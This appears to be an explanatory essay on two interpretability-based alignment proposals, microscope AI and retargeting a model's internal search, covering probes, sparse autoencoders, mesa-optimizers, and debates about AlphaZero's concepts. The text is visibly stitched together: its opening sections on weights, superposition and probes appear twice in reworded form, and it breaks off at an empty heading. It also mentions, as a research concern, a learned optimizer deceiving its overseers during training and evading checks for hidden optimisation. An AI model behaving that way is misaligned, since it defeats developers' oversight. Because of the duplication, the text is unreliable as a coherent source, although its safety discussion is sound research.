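# Microscope AI and retargeting a model's internal search

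## Neural networks, their internals and the two proposals

Microscope AI and retargeting the search are two proposals for using powerful AI systems safely. Both rely on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. In microscope AI, people train a model to predict a set of data, then study its internals to find out what it has learned about that data. They use this knowledge to make their own decisions, and the model itself never acts. Microscope AI is one of the proposals in Hubinger's (2020) *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*.

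Retargeting the search is meant for systems that act. Such a system may contain a general-purpose search, a process that takes a wide range of goals as input and finds plans for them. If it does, people could locate that process and set its goal directly. John Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022).

Both proposals require more of interpretability than a safety check on a finished system would. For microscope AI, people would have to understand a network's internals well enough to extract knowledge from them, and for retargeting, well enough to insert a goal. Whether they can do this depends on what a trained network contains and how much they can learn about it with the available tools.

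### Weights and activations

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

The weights start out random, and gradient descent adjusts them. The training program runs the network on an example and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight rose a little, and moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

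w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Take a network with one weight, which outputs w times its input, and suppose the input 2 should give 6. With w = 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is −16, so a step with η = 0.1 moves w to 2.6. The output is then 5.2 and the error falls to 0.64. Training a large language model applies the same procedure to billions of weights at once.

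Developers design the training process but don't write the resulting skills into the network. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the mechanisms training produces.

The weights normally stay fixed after training. Activations are the numbers the layers compute while turning an input into an output, so they differ from input to input. A layer with 4,000 neurons produces 4,000 activations for each word it processes, and one can treat that list as an arrow in a space of 4,000 dimensions. Some neurons respond to only one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes interpretability much harder.

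### Features, directions and superposition

Researchers use "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog. The word has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions but did not commit firmly to any. Their working picture is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the activations on an input are the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

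The directions may not line up with neurons for two reasons. First, nothing may favour the neuron axes, so the whole set of directions can sit at an angle to them. Second, the network may represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can use these extra directions if its features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

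Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks that squeeze a list of feature values f into fewer dimensions and then try to recover it:

h = Wf,  f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

One of these models had to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When features were present most of the time, it represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

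The pentagon's arrows stand 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present with strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along the two far ones. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying the ReLU leaves only the true feature, reduced to 0.69. If two features that are not neighbours are both present with strength 1, the reading along each is 0.19, while the reading for the absent feature between them is 0.62. The same subtraction and ReLU then remove both present features and keep the absent one. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if such combinations are rare.

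Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition, since perpendicular directions tilted away from the neuron axes produce them too. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent work on interpretable features with more complicated geometry than a single direction. It is therefore defensible to claim only that *some* concepts are directions, which means the tools below can work some of the time but aren't guaranteed to find everything.

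### Four tools and what they can establish

Probes and sparse autoencoders read activations without changing them. Activation patching and steering vectors change the activations so that researchers can see the effect on the output, which gives better evidence about what causes the output.

A **probe** is a small classifier trained to read specific information from a network's activations. To test whether a model's activations encode that a sentence is in French, a researcher could run a thousand labelled sentences through the model, half of them French, and record the activations h at some layer. She then fits a direction v and a threshold so that v · h is above the threshold for French sentences and below it for the rest. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the information is present at that layer and easy to extract.

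Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the network's output, and they would use probes only to generate hypotheses. A probe trained to detect French might also detect politics instead, if all the French sentences came from parliamentary records. A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map able to recover every combination of features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of features present at once, while more sophisticated decoders need far less. Probes also find only what somebody thought to label, which is a problem for microscope AI because much of its appeal lies in knowledge that people do not yet have.

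**The sparse autoencoder** needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns the activations h into a long list of strengths f, most of them zero, and a decoder adds up the corresponding dictionary directions to give a reconstruction ĥ. In its standard form, training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

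The first term is the reconstruction loss, which measures the difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a coefficient λ. The dictionary directions have to keep a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. For a French sentence about a dog, the result might be 2.1 times one direction plus 1.4 times another, with a penalty of 3.5λ. A researcher then looks at which other texts activate each direction. If the texts for one direction are all French and the texts for the other are all about dogs, she has two candidate features that she didn't have to specify in advance.

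Such a result shows that a short, readable description of the activations exists, but the network may not compute with those same pieces. In a test cited by Sharkey and colleagues, Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million directions. The model's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the dictionary was missing much that mattered. Dictionaries also split concepts in odd ways. A direction for words beginning with "e" can fail to activate on "elephant" because a separate elephant direction has absorbed that case. Shi and colleagues cite the most worrying finding, which I think is underrated in the wider debate. Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

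## Neural networks, their internals and the two proposals

Microscope AI and retargeting the search are two proposals for using powerful AI systems safely through interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. In microscope AI, people train a model to predict a body of data, then study the model's internals to find out what it has learned about that data. They use this knowledge to make their own decisions, and the model itself never acts. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes microscope AI as one of its proposals.

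Retargeting the search applies to systems that act. Such a system may contain a general-purpose search, a process that takes a wide range of goals as input and finds plans for achieving them. If it does, people could locate that process and set its goal directly, as John Wentworth proposed in 2022 in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*.

Both proposals require more from interpretability than a safety check on a finished system would. People would have to understand a network's internals well enough to extract knowledge from them, for microscope AI, or to give the network a new goal, for retargeting. Whether they can depends on what a trained network contains and how much they can learn about it with the available tools.

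### Weights and activations

A neural network is a series of layers that do arithmetic. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

The weights start out random, and gradient descent adjusts them. The training program runs the network on an example and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight rose a little, and moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

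w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and outputs w times its input, and the input 2 should give 6. With w = 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is −16, so a step with η = 0.1 moves w to 2.6. The output is now 5.2 and the error is 0.64. Training a large language model applies the same procedure to billions of weights at once.

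Developers design the training process rather than writing the resulting skills into the network. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the mechanisms this process produces.

In ordinary use the weights stay fixed after training. Activations are the numbers the layers compute while turning an input into an output, so they differ from input to input. A layer with 4,000 neurons produces 4,000 activations for each word it processes, and one can treat that list as an arrow in a space of 4,000 dimensions. Some neurons stand for one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes interpretability much harder.

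### Features, directions and superposition

Researchers use "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog. The word has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and did not commit firmly to any of them. They provisionally treat a feature as a direction in activation space, and the activations on an input as the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

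The directions can fail to line up with neurons for two reasons. First, there may be nothing favouring the neuron axes, so the whole set of directions can sit at an angle to them. Second, the network may represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can use these extra directions if its features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

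Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks that squeeze a list of feature values f into fewer dimensions and then try to recover it:

h = Wf,  f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

One of these models had to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, it represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

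The pentagon's arrows are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present with strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each neighbour and −0.81 along the two far directions. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying the ReLU leaves only the true feature, at 0.69. If two features that are not neighbours are present together, each reads 0.19 and is set to zero, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62 and stays positive, so the readout is wrong about all three. Superposition is therefore useful only if such combinations are rare.

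Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, add that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, since tilting a set of perfectly perpendicular directions away from the neuron axes also produces them. Not every feature is a single direction, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent work on interpretable features with more complicated geometry. The defensible claim is that *some* concepts are directions, which is enough for the tools below to work some of the time but does not guarantee that they find everything.

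### Four tools and what they can establish

Probes and sparse autoencoders read activations without changing them. Activation patching and steering vectors give better evidence about causes because they change the activations, which lets a researcher see the effect on the output.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a network's activations. To test whether a model's activations indicate that a sentence is in French, a researcher could run a thousand labelled sentences through the model, half of them French, and record the activations h at some layer. She would then fit a direction v and a threshold so that v · h is above the threshold for French sentences and below it for the rest. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the information is present at that layer and easy to extract.

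Even when a probe detects a feature, the network may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they would use probes only to generate hypotheses. The probe may also be detecting something else. If all the French sentences came from parliamentary records, a probe for French might be detecting politics. A linear probe's failure is also only weak evidence that a feature is absent. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map able to recover every combination of features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number present at once, while more sophisticated decoders can work with far less. Probes also find only what somebody thought to label, which is a problem for microscope AI because much of its appeal lies in knowledge that people do not yet have.

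A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, only two layers deep, that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns the activations h into a long list of strengths f, most of them zero, and a decoder adds up the corresponding dictionary directions to give a reconstruction ĥ. In the standard form, training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

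The reconstruction loss, ‖h − ĥ‖², grows with the difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The sparsity penalty, λ Σ|fᵢ|, grows with the total strength of the directions used, and λ sets its weight. The dictionary directions must have a bounded length, or training could lower the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions huge. For a French sentence about a dog, the result might be 2.1 times one direction plus 1.4 times another, with a penalty of 3.5λ. A researcher then looks at which other texts activate each direction. If one responds to French and the other to dogs, she has found two candidate features without specifying them in advance.

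Such a result shows that a short, readable description of the activations exists, but there are reasons to doubt that the network computes with those same pieces. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test by Gao and colleagues, who replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million directions. The model's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the dictionary was missing a good deal that mattered. Dictionaries also divide concepts in odd ways. For example, a direction for words beginning with "e" can fail to activate on "elephant" because a separate elephant direction has absorbed that case. More worryingly, Shi and colleagues report a finding by Korznikov and colleagues that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

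Activation patching tests what a model's activations cause by replacing some of those in one run with those from another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of two prompts, "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". A researcher saves the activations from the Italian prompt, runs the French one, and overwrites its activations at one place with the saved ones. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that place carries something that causes the difference between the two answers.

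This is causal evidence, but only about what differs between the prompts, not about what they share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city. The flip also doesn't show whether the patch carried, say, the country or the capital already looked up. A patch with no effect is hard to interpret too, because networks sometimes have backup components that take over when another one fails. Patching may also put the network in a state it never reaches by itself, where its behaviour can be unrepresentative.

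A steering vector is a direction added to a network's activations to change its behaviour. To build one for French, a researcher could average the activations over many French sentences, subtract the average over their English translations, and call the difference v. Later, on an English prompt, she replaces the activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. If the model continues in French, the direction causally influences the output's language. Sharkey and colleagues describe work by Arditi and colleagues, who found a direction in chat models that causally affects whether the models refuse harmful requests.

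Success here does not show that the network normally uses v to produce French, or that v contains only French, since adding a direction can have side effects. It also does not show that a search has been retargeted, which would require giving the search a new goal. Similarly, pushing a robot to the left changes where it goes without giving it a new destination to plan for.

### Predictive models, agents and two alignment problems

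A predictive model is trained to predict data, such as the next word or a missing part of a sequence. An agent chooses actions in the world to bring about outcomes. For example, a network that forecasts the water level behind a dam is a predictive model, while a controller that opens the gates to keep the level steady is an agent. The distinction depends partly on use, because a language model that completes text becomes part of an agent once other software carries out the commands it writes. Microscope AI is designed to use a predictive model without making it an agent or part of one.

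Training can go wrong in two separate ways. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that matches what people want. If engineers reward the dam controller only for keeping the water level steady, a controller that floods the valley downstream can earn the maximum reward. Inner alignment is the problem of making the trained model pursue the objective it was trained on. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward in those mazes, so in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent may skillfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

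Retargeting is meant to solve this inner problem by having developers write the goal into the model directly, instead of relying on training to instill it. It doesn't make choosing the right goal any easier.

### The mesa-optimizer and the argument for expecting one

Hubinger and colleagues define an "optimizer" strictly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search; the person who designed it was the optimizer. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible weights. If the network it produces also runs a search, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. Evolution is a loose analogy, as they stress. It selected for genetic fitness and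 produced humans, whose brains plan for many other things and who sometimes decide not to have children.

Their case for why training might produce such a thing starts from the variety of situations a network has to handle. Optimisation can happen during training, which tunes heuristics (shortcuts that estimate which options are promising without working them all out), or it can happen when the network runs, as a search. Suppose training has P bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates, and there are N situations, each needing a completely different policy. Building a search that supplies x bits at run time costs f(x). What is left over goes into heuristics and has to stretch across all N situations, while the search can devote itself to whichever situation comes up. The optimisation that each situation receives is therefore

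(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose each bit of search takes 100 bits of training effort. With 10 situations, the same effort could produce 10 bits of heuristics for each one, so search is the worse choice. With 1,000 situations, it could produce only a tenth of a bit for each, so search is much better.

The paper calls this a toy model. The model's conclusion depends on the assumption that no two situations share a policy. Real situations overlap, so a shortcut learned in one often helps in another, which reduces the advantage of search.

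Training may also produce search as a form of compression, because it tends to favour simple solutions. A general procedure for solving mazes can be much shorter to specify than the full list of turns through one long maze, so a strong enough preference for short descriptions could yield a maze solver even if training contained only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that predicting people, who plan, might require planning. In that case, purely predictive models could learn to search too.

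Other pressures work against learned search. Search takes time, so training that rewards speed favours heuristics computed in advance. Gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, and a partly formed search algorithm may not improve performance. The 2019 paper is openly theoretical. It offers no trained network as a clear example of a learned optimizer, predicts them mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, and concedes that without a precise general definition of "optimizer" it would be hard to tell whether a given network is one.

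Wentworth's retargeting plan assumes a mesa-optimizer whose search would work about as well for a goal it has never had. Some mesa-optimizers may not meet this condition. The maze solver, for example, accepts any maze, but it might only ever search for the exit, using shortcuts that all depend on that goal.

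## Microscope AI: reading a model instead of letting it act

Microscope AI grew out of work on visualising data. Chris Olah's *Visualizing Representations* (2015) includes a map of Wikipedia drawn from the internals of a neural network. Researchers at Google had trained the network to predict which words appear in a passage, and in the process it learned a list of numbers for every English article, with similar lists for similar articles. Olah took a random sample of articles and reduced their lists to two dimensions, using a method that keeps neighbouring points close together. Sports, music, films, species and science formed large regions on the map, and tennis formed a small region inside sports. The size of the sports region surprised Olah at first, but many athletes, teams, stadiums and seasons have their own articles.

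He learned about Wikipedia from the map, as well as about the network. He compared the network to a telescope, which people can study for its own sake but mainly use to see the stars. In his view, understanding a model requires understanding the data it works on, and microscope AI depends on this link.

The data may not match the world, though. Olah also took the direction from "woman" to "man" in a set of word embeddings and found that the words furthest along it had to do with the military, leadership and sport. He treated this as a finding about how people write, and expected other texts to give other words. A model trained on medical papers would likewise contain the mistakes those papers share.

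*Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, 2017) presents a tool that uses a model's internals to design fonts. The network was trained on more than 50,000 fonts and draws a letter from 40 numbers. To make a font bolder, the tool averages the 40 numbers over some bold fonts, subtracts the average over fonts that aren't bold, and adds a little of the difference to the new font. Steering vectors come from the same kind of subtraction. A program that simply thickens every line soon fills in the hole in a capital A, but the network also lowers the crossbar, which keeps the hole open. Professional designers often do this too, because it makes the letter easier to read, but the network learned it from examples.

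Carter and Nielsen hoped that people would absorb such principles and think differently as a result. They contrasted this with treating AI as an oracle that solves problems while its users learn nothing. They admitted that the principle about holes was only implicit in the model. The tool applies it, but a person still has to notice it and put it into words.

The idea reached AI safety researchers through Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which he wrote after long exchanges with Olah. In a comment on the post, Olah called it pretty accurate. He said Carter and Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea, and he credited the researcher Nick Cammarata with the term "microscope AI".

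Hubinger lists four ways interpretability could make advanced AI safer, in Olah's order of importance. Developers could inspect a finished model and start again if they find a problem. They could design models from an understanding of how they work, instead of relying on trial and error as they do now. They could also give a model feedback on how it reached an answer. Finally, they could build microscopes instead of agents. Olah ranked this last because he agreed that agents would probably outcompete microscopes, but he still thought safety researchers had accepted too readily that somebody must build agents.

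### The two steps

Hubinger turned the idea into a procedure in his 2020 overview. People first train a predictive model on data they want to understand, while using interpretability tools to check that it isn't performing any optimisation. If they find any, they stop. Otherwise they use the tools to work out what the model has learned, and use that in their own decisions.

Suppose a hospital trains a network to predict which patients will return within a month. Researchers find no sign of search inside the network, so they go on to study its features. One feature is active when two blood values rise together, even if each is still in the normal range. Doctors had never considered the two together. They can now investigate the cause and run a trial without having to use the network to assess patients.

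The 2019 post was less strict about the last step, since it let people use an automated process to turn the insights into actions. In the 2020 version, people make the decisions, which better fits the proposal's purpose of keeping the model from becoming part of an agent.

The check for optimisation changes the inner alignment problem from giving a mesa-optimizer the right objective to making sure there is no mesa-optimizer. However, Hubinger considers it an open question whether anyone can sensibly separate optimisation from modelling. A world model that can answer "what is the best action for this agent here?" probably has to run some kind of optimisation. Developers would need to exclude such questions, get the answers without optimisation, or show that the optimisation is safe. They would also have to detect any optimisation before the model could deceive them, which is a danger during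 training itself.

### How a microscope differs from an oracle

An oracle is a system that people use by asking it questions and relying on its answers. According to Hubinger's 2019 post, Olah likes to explain the difference between an oracle and a microscope with Google Translate. Google Translate is like an oracle because a user enters a sentence and gets a translation. The corresponding microscope would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge inside the system. A linguist might use it to find out when French speakers use the subjunctive, including in contexts that no grammar book lists.

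Commenters on the post disagreed about why this should be safer. Gurkenglas argued that developers must somehow give an oracle an incentive to produce useful answers, while a microscope just forms an internal model for people to extract. Olah said this matched his own reasons. Ofer replied that a predictive model also has something like an incentive, because training rewards it for answering questions such as "what is the next word?", and thought the real difference was in how people use the model after training.

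Ofer seems to be right. The same language model is an oracle when someone asks it questions and a microscope when a researcher only studies its internals, so calling it a microscope doesn't make its training any safer.

The change in use does remove one risk, that of people acting on an answer the system chose for its effect on them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the related point in the same discussion that the important safety feature of microscope AI is that the model doesn't consider the consequences of its outputs, so it can't plan to manipulate anyone. Oracles can have this feature only if somebody builds them that way, and agents can't have it at all, since even a robot vacuum cleaner has to predict what its motors will do.

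### What counts as only reading

Proposals differ in what they let people do with the model. In the strictest version, nobody runs the network after training and researchers study only the weights. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) describes the weights as the fundamental thing to understand, because the network's behaviour arises from them. But a ban on running the network would exclude most current tools, including probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patching, because they work on activations, which exist only when the network runs.

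A looser version would let researchers run the network on inputs they choose, stop it halfway through the layers and read the activations there. The network would never produce an output for anyone to act on, but if it contained a search, some of that search could still take place before the stopping point.

Studying the internals of a system that already acts departs further from microscope AI. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had criticised microscope AI in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), later admired a study that found new chess concepts inside the program AlphaZero, but objected that AlphaZero is an agent and so not a pure microscope. He also thought the method was closer to a detailed analysis of behaviour, partly guided by the internals.

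Byrnes wanted people to build a separate interface for querying the world model instead of training one. He hoped it would show causal relationships as well as features, and perhaps search causal pathways for ways to bring about a desired result. In the hospital example, a doctor could ask it how to reduce the number of patients who return.

That last function makes the interface a planner. People would have written its search and chosen its goal, so they would understand that search much better than one that emerged in training. But the outer alignment problem would return, because the interface might suggest refusing to readmit anyone.

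Thane Ruthenis's *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) argues that tools for reading and editing an AI's world model would be enough for robust alignment, even if the AI's goals and plans remained opaque. People could discard everything except the world model and train a new decision-making component to use it, or write a general-purpose search over it by hand. If those plans failed, they could still study the extracted world model for new insights. Ruthenis calls this last option an oracle, but it is microscope AI under the definition used here.

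Ruthenis expects the world model to be easier to read than the rest of the system because many other components have to use it. A planner and a large set of learned habits can share one store of concepts only if the store has a consistent format. Researchers who worked out that format could then interpret the whole world model at once, instead of one feature at a time as they must now. He also relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different learners arrive at the same high-level concepts as humans.

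Ruthenis acknowledges that the evidence from language models is less encouraging. He cites work on ROME, a method for editing the facts a model has stored. After researchers used it to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model wrote about the tower as if it were there, but didn't bring up the tower when the subject was Rome. A model that kept all its facts about Rome in one place should have done both. Ruthenis thinks researchers have partly overlooked the unified world model, but that it may also be partly absent until systems become more capable. If it is partly absent, experiments on today's models can't do much to confirm or refute his theory.

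Ruthenis also explains why a world model may leave things out. An AI trained to drive would learn about heavy clouds, since rain affects visibility, but not about planes overhead, which don't affect driving. A microscope can reveal only what was useful to learn for the training task. This favors training on prediction, since predicting a whole body of data well requires learning more of its content than choosing actions for one purpose does.

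A later proposal, *Research Agenda*, aims to produce an "inert" world model with no agent on top of it. The proposal is cautiously optimistic, but warns that anything optimised strongly enough to be useful is inherently dangerous, even if it isn't an agent.

### Turning a network back into code

Whichever version people choose, they have to understand what they find. Olah describes his work as reverse engineering neural networks into algorithms that humans can understand. With ordinary software, a compiler translates source code into machine instructions that are very hard to read, and a reverse engineer tries to recover something like the source. A neural network's weights are like those machine instructions.

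According to Hubinger's account, Olah expects the recovered code to be enormous, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel. He still thinks it could be understandable and faithful to the model. His main reason is that networks seem to learn meaningful features, so people willing to put in enough work could go through every neuron. He contrasts this approach with interpretability research that only approximates what a network does in particular cases.

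The analogy is imperfect because the compiled program came from readable source code, and nobody wrote source code for the network. Training could have produced a mechanism with no description that is both complete and readable.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, asked in the comments what "faithful" meant. He thought the task was impossible if the code had to give exactly the same outputs as the network, since networks work with continuous quantities and ordinary code is discrete. He also wasn't sure how it could work if the code only had to capture the important elements. He suggested trying the method on a network of about 100 neurons.

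Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team at OpenAI, replied that faithfulness is a matter of degree, since rounding in computer arithmetic makes exact agreement nearly impossible. His working standard was that people should be able to replace the original with the interpretable version without affecting final accuracy. They could round weights up or down and remove any that made no difference, but a simplified approximation wouldn't count. Goh also pointed out that people can understand numerical algorithms, so the recovered code doesn't have to be discrete. His team was already attempting this on a fairly sophisticated vision model.

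Goh's standard is demanding enough that the GPT-4 reconstructions described earlier would fail it, since swapping them in made the model's predictions much worse. But it can still miss differences between a network and its replacement, because accuracy is an average. If each classifies 9,000 of 10,000 images correctly but they make their mistakes on different images, they disagree on 2,000 of them. This might not matter much to someone who wants to learn what distinguishes two breeds of dog, but it matters a great deal to someone checking for hidden optimisation, which might affect the output only in rare cases.

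### Olah's curve and the doubts about it

Olah's optimism also depends on how interpretability changes as models improve, which he illustrates with a curve that Hubinger's post explains. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand because each coefficient has a clear meaning. Somewhat more powerful models are confusing. Olah's theory is that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled substitutes. As models improve further, their concepts become crisper and easier to recognise. He expects this to continue until roughly human-level performance, after which the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien, making models harder to interpret again.

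Olah's main evidence is that the image classifier InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the less powerful AlexNet. This supports only the rising part of the curve. When Ofer asked where on the curve the Go program AlphaGo Zero would be, Olah said he could only speculate. He guessed that it had abstractions human players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. He expected the falling part of the curve to be like this in general, with extremely useful concepts that take more and more work to learn.

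This curve is a problem for microscope AI because a model near the peak would be the easiest to read, but people would already have many of its concepts. People could still learn new facts from it, as in the hospital example, where both blood values were familiar and only the combination was new. New concepts would come mainly from models past the peak, which are harder to read. Hubinger suspects that the curve falls because an unaided human can't keep up, and that an overseer with AI assistance might avoid the fall. But that overseer would have to trust the assistants' answers, which brings back some of the reliance on oracles that microscope AI is supposed to remove.

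Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, doubted the evidence for the curve in a later review of Hubinger's post. He wrote that better image classifiers appear to use concepts closer to human ones, but that it is hard to be confident what a concept is without knowing how the network constructs it. Researchers can search for the image that activates a neuron most strongly, but a wide enough search produces a bizarre, unrecognizable image. Filan took this as a sign that researchers don't really understand what the neuron represents.

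He also argued that the concepts a system uses can be simple but hard to recover. People have concepts that other people understand easily, yet neuroscientists struggle to reconstruct them from the brain's wiring and chemistry. This is a serious problem for Olah's argument, because even if the curve correctly describes the concepts, it may not describe how hard they are to find. Filan was intrigued by microscope AI but not convinced, partly because he knew of nothing new that people had learned about go by looking inside go programs.

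Olah had already addressed some doubts of this kind in the original discussion. He said critics tend to accept the progress on vision models and then name some property, such as planning, language or size, that will make other models different. He found the concern reasonable, but recalled that in 2013 many people had also thought it impossible to really understand vision models. Filan acknowledged that Olah's team had since published real findings about networks' internals. But he objected that the team had inspected weights and neurons by hand, which he didn't expect to work for much larger models.

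Sparse autoencoders have since automated part of that work. In a review of his own criticisms, Segerie wrote that the autoencoders had worked better than he expected and that he might have been wrong about whether researchers could list a model's features. He still doubted that a fixed list would be enough to reconstruct a whole model, because some features may be spread across several layers or exist only while the model is running.

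## What has been learned from the insides of chess and go programs

Microscope AI is useful only if people can learn something new from a model. In most fields this is hard to test. If a network's internals suggested an idea about cancer, confirming it might take years, and doctors might disagree about whether it was new. Testing is easier in board games. The best programs beat every human player, so they may well contain knowledge that people lack. Tournament results show who the strongest human players are, and researchers can check whether those players have learned something by giving them new positions to solve. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave similar reasons for studying chess in her talk *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023).

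Go had already provided an informal test. In his review of *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Filan pointed out that go players had had access for a couple of years to open-source programs stronger than AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The programs changed how people play, as players saw which corner sequences the programs chose and revised their opinions about which side those sequences favour. Players also reviewed their own games using the programs' win probabilities and suggested continuations.

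All of these lessons came from the programs' outputs. Filan doubted microscope AI partly because he knew of no such lessons from their internals, although some researchers had tried to visualise the networks. As far as he knew, nobody could even tell whether the programs understood the mathematics of the late endgame. This should be unusually easy to check, because the late endgame is the only part of go with a satisfactory mathematical theory. He wasn't sure whether researchers had failed or had hardly tried, but he thought microscope AI should be useful here if it was promising at all.

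Go is a harsh test of microscope AI in one respect, because players have little reason to study a go program's weights. The program's moves are harmless, so players can run it to see what it would play. Microscope AI is meant for models that people don't want to use that way.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

Most of the research on this question uses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. It combines a trained neural network with a tree search written by people. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move, called the policy, and an estimate of the game's result, called the value. The search uses these numbers to explore possible continuations, focusing on the promising ones.

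McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for a broad range of human chess concepts in the network. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish, a chess engine whose older versions score a position on human-defined properties such as king safety. A king safety probe is trained to predict Stockfish's score for that property from the network's activations. Repeating this for different layers and stages of training shows where and when the information appears.

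The 2022 journal version of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could accurately predict many human concepts from the trained network, although nothing in training had rewarded AlphaZero for playing like a person. A method that needed no labels also found several patterns in the activations that people could interpret. AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed rapidly around the time many of the human concepts became predictable.

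This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to read such a network, but it isn't yet microscope AI. Segerie objected that the study had found no new chess strategy. The probes looked for concepts Stockfish already used, so they could only show when AlphaZero acquired ideas people had already defined. He also doubted that anyone could learn category theory by reverse engineering the mathematician Terence Tao's brain.

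The objection is correct about the probes, but it doesn't show that the network contains nothing new, or that another method couldn't find it.

### The case for looking beyond human concepts

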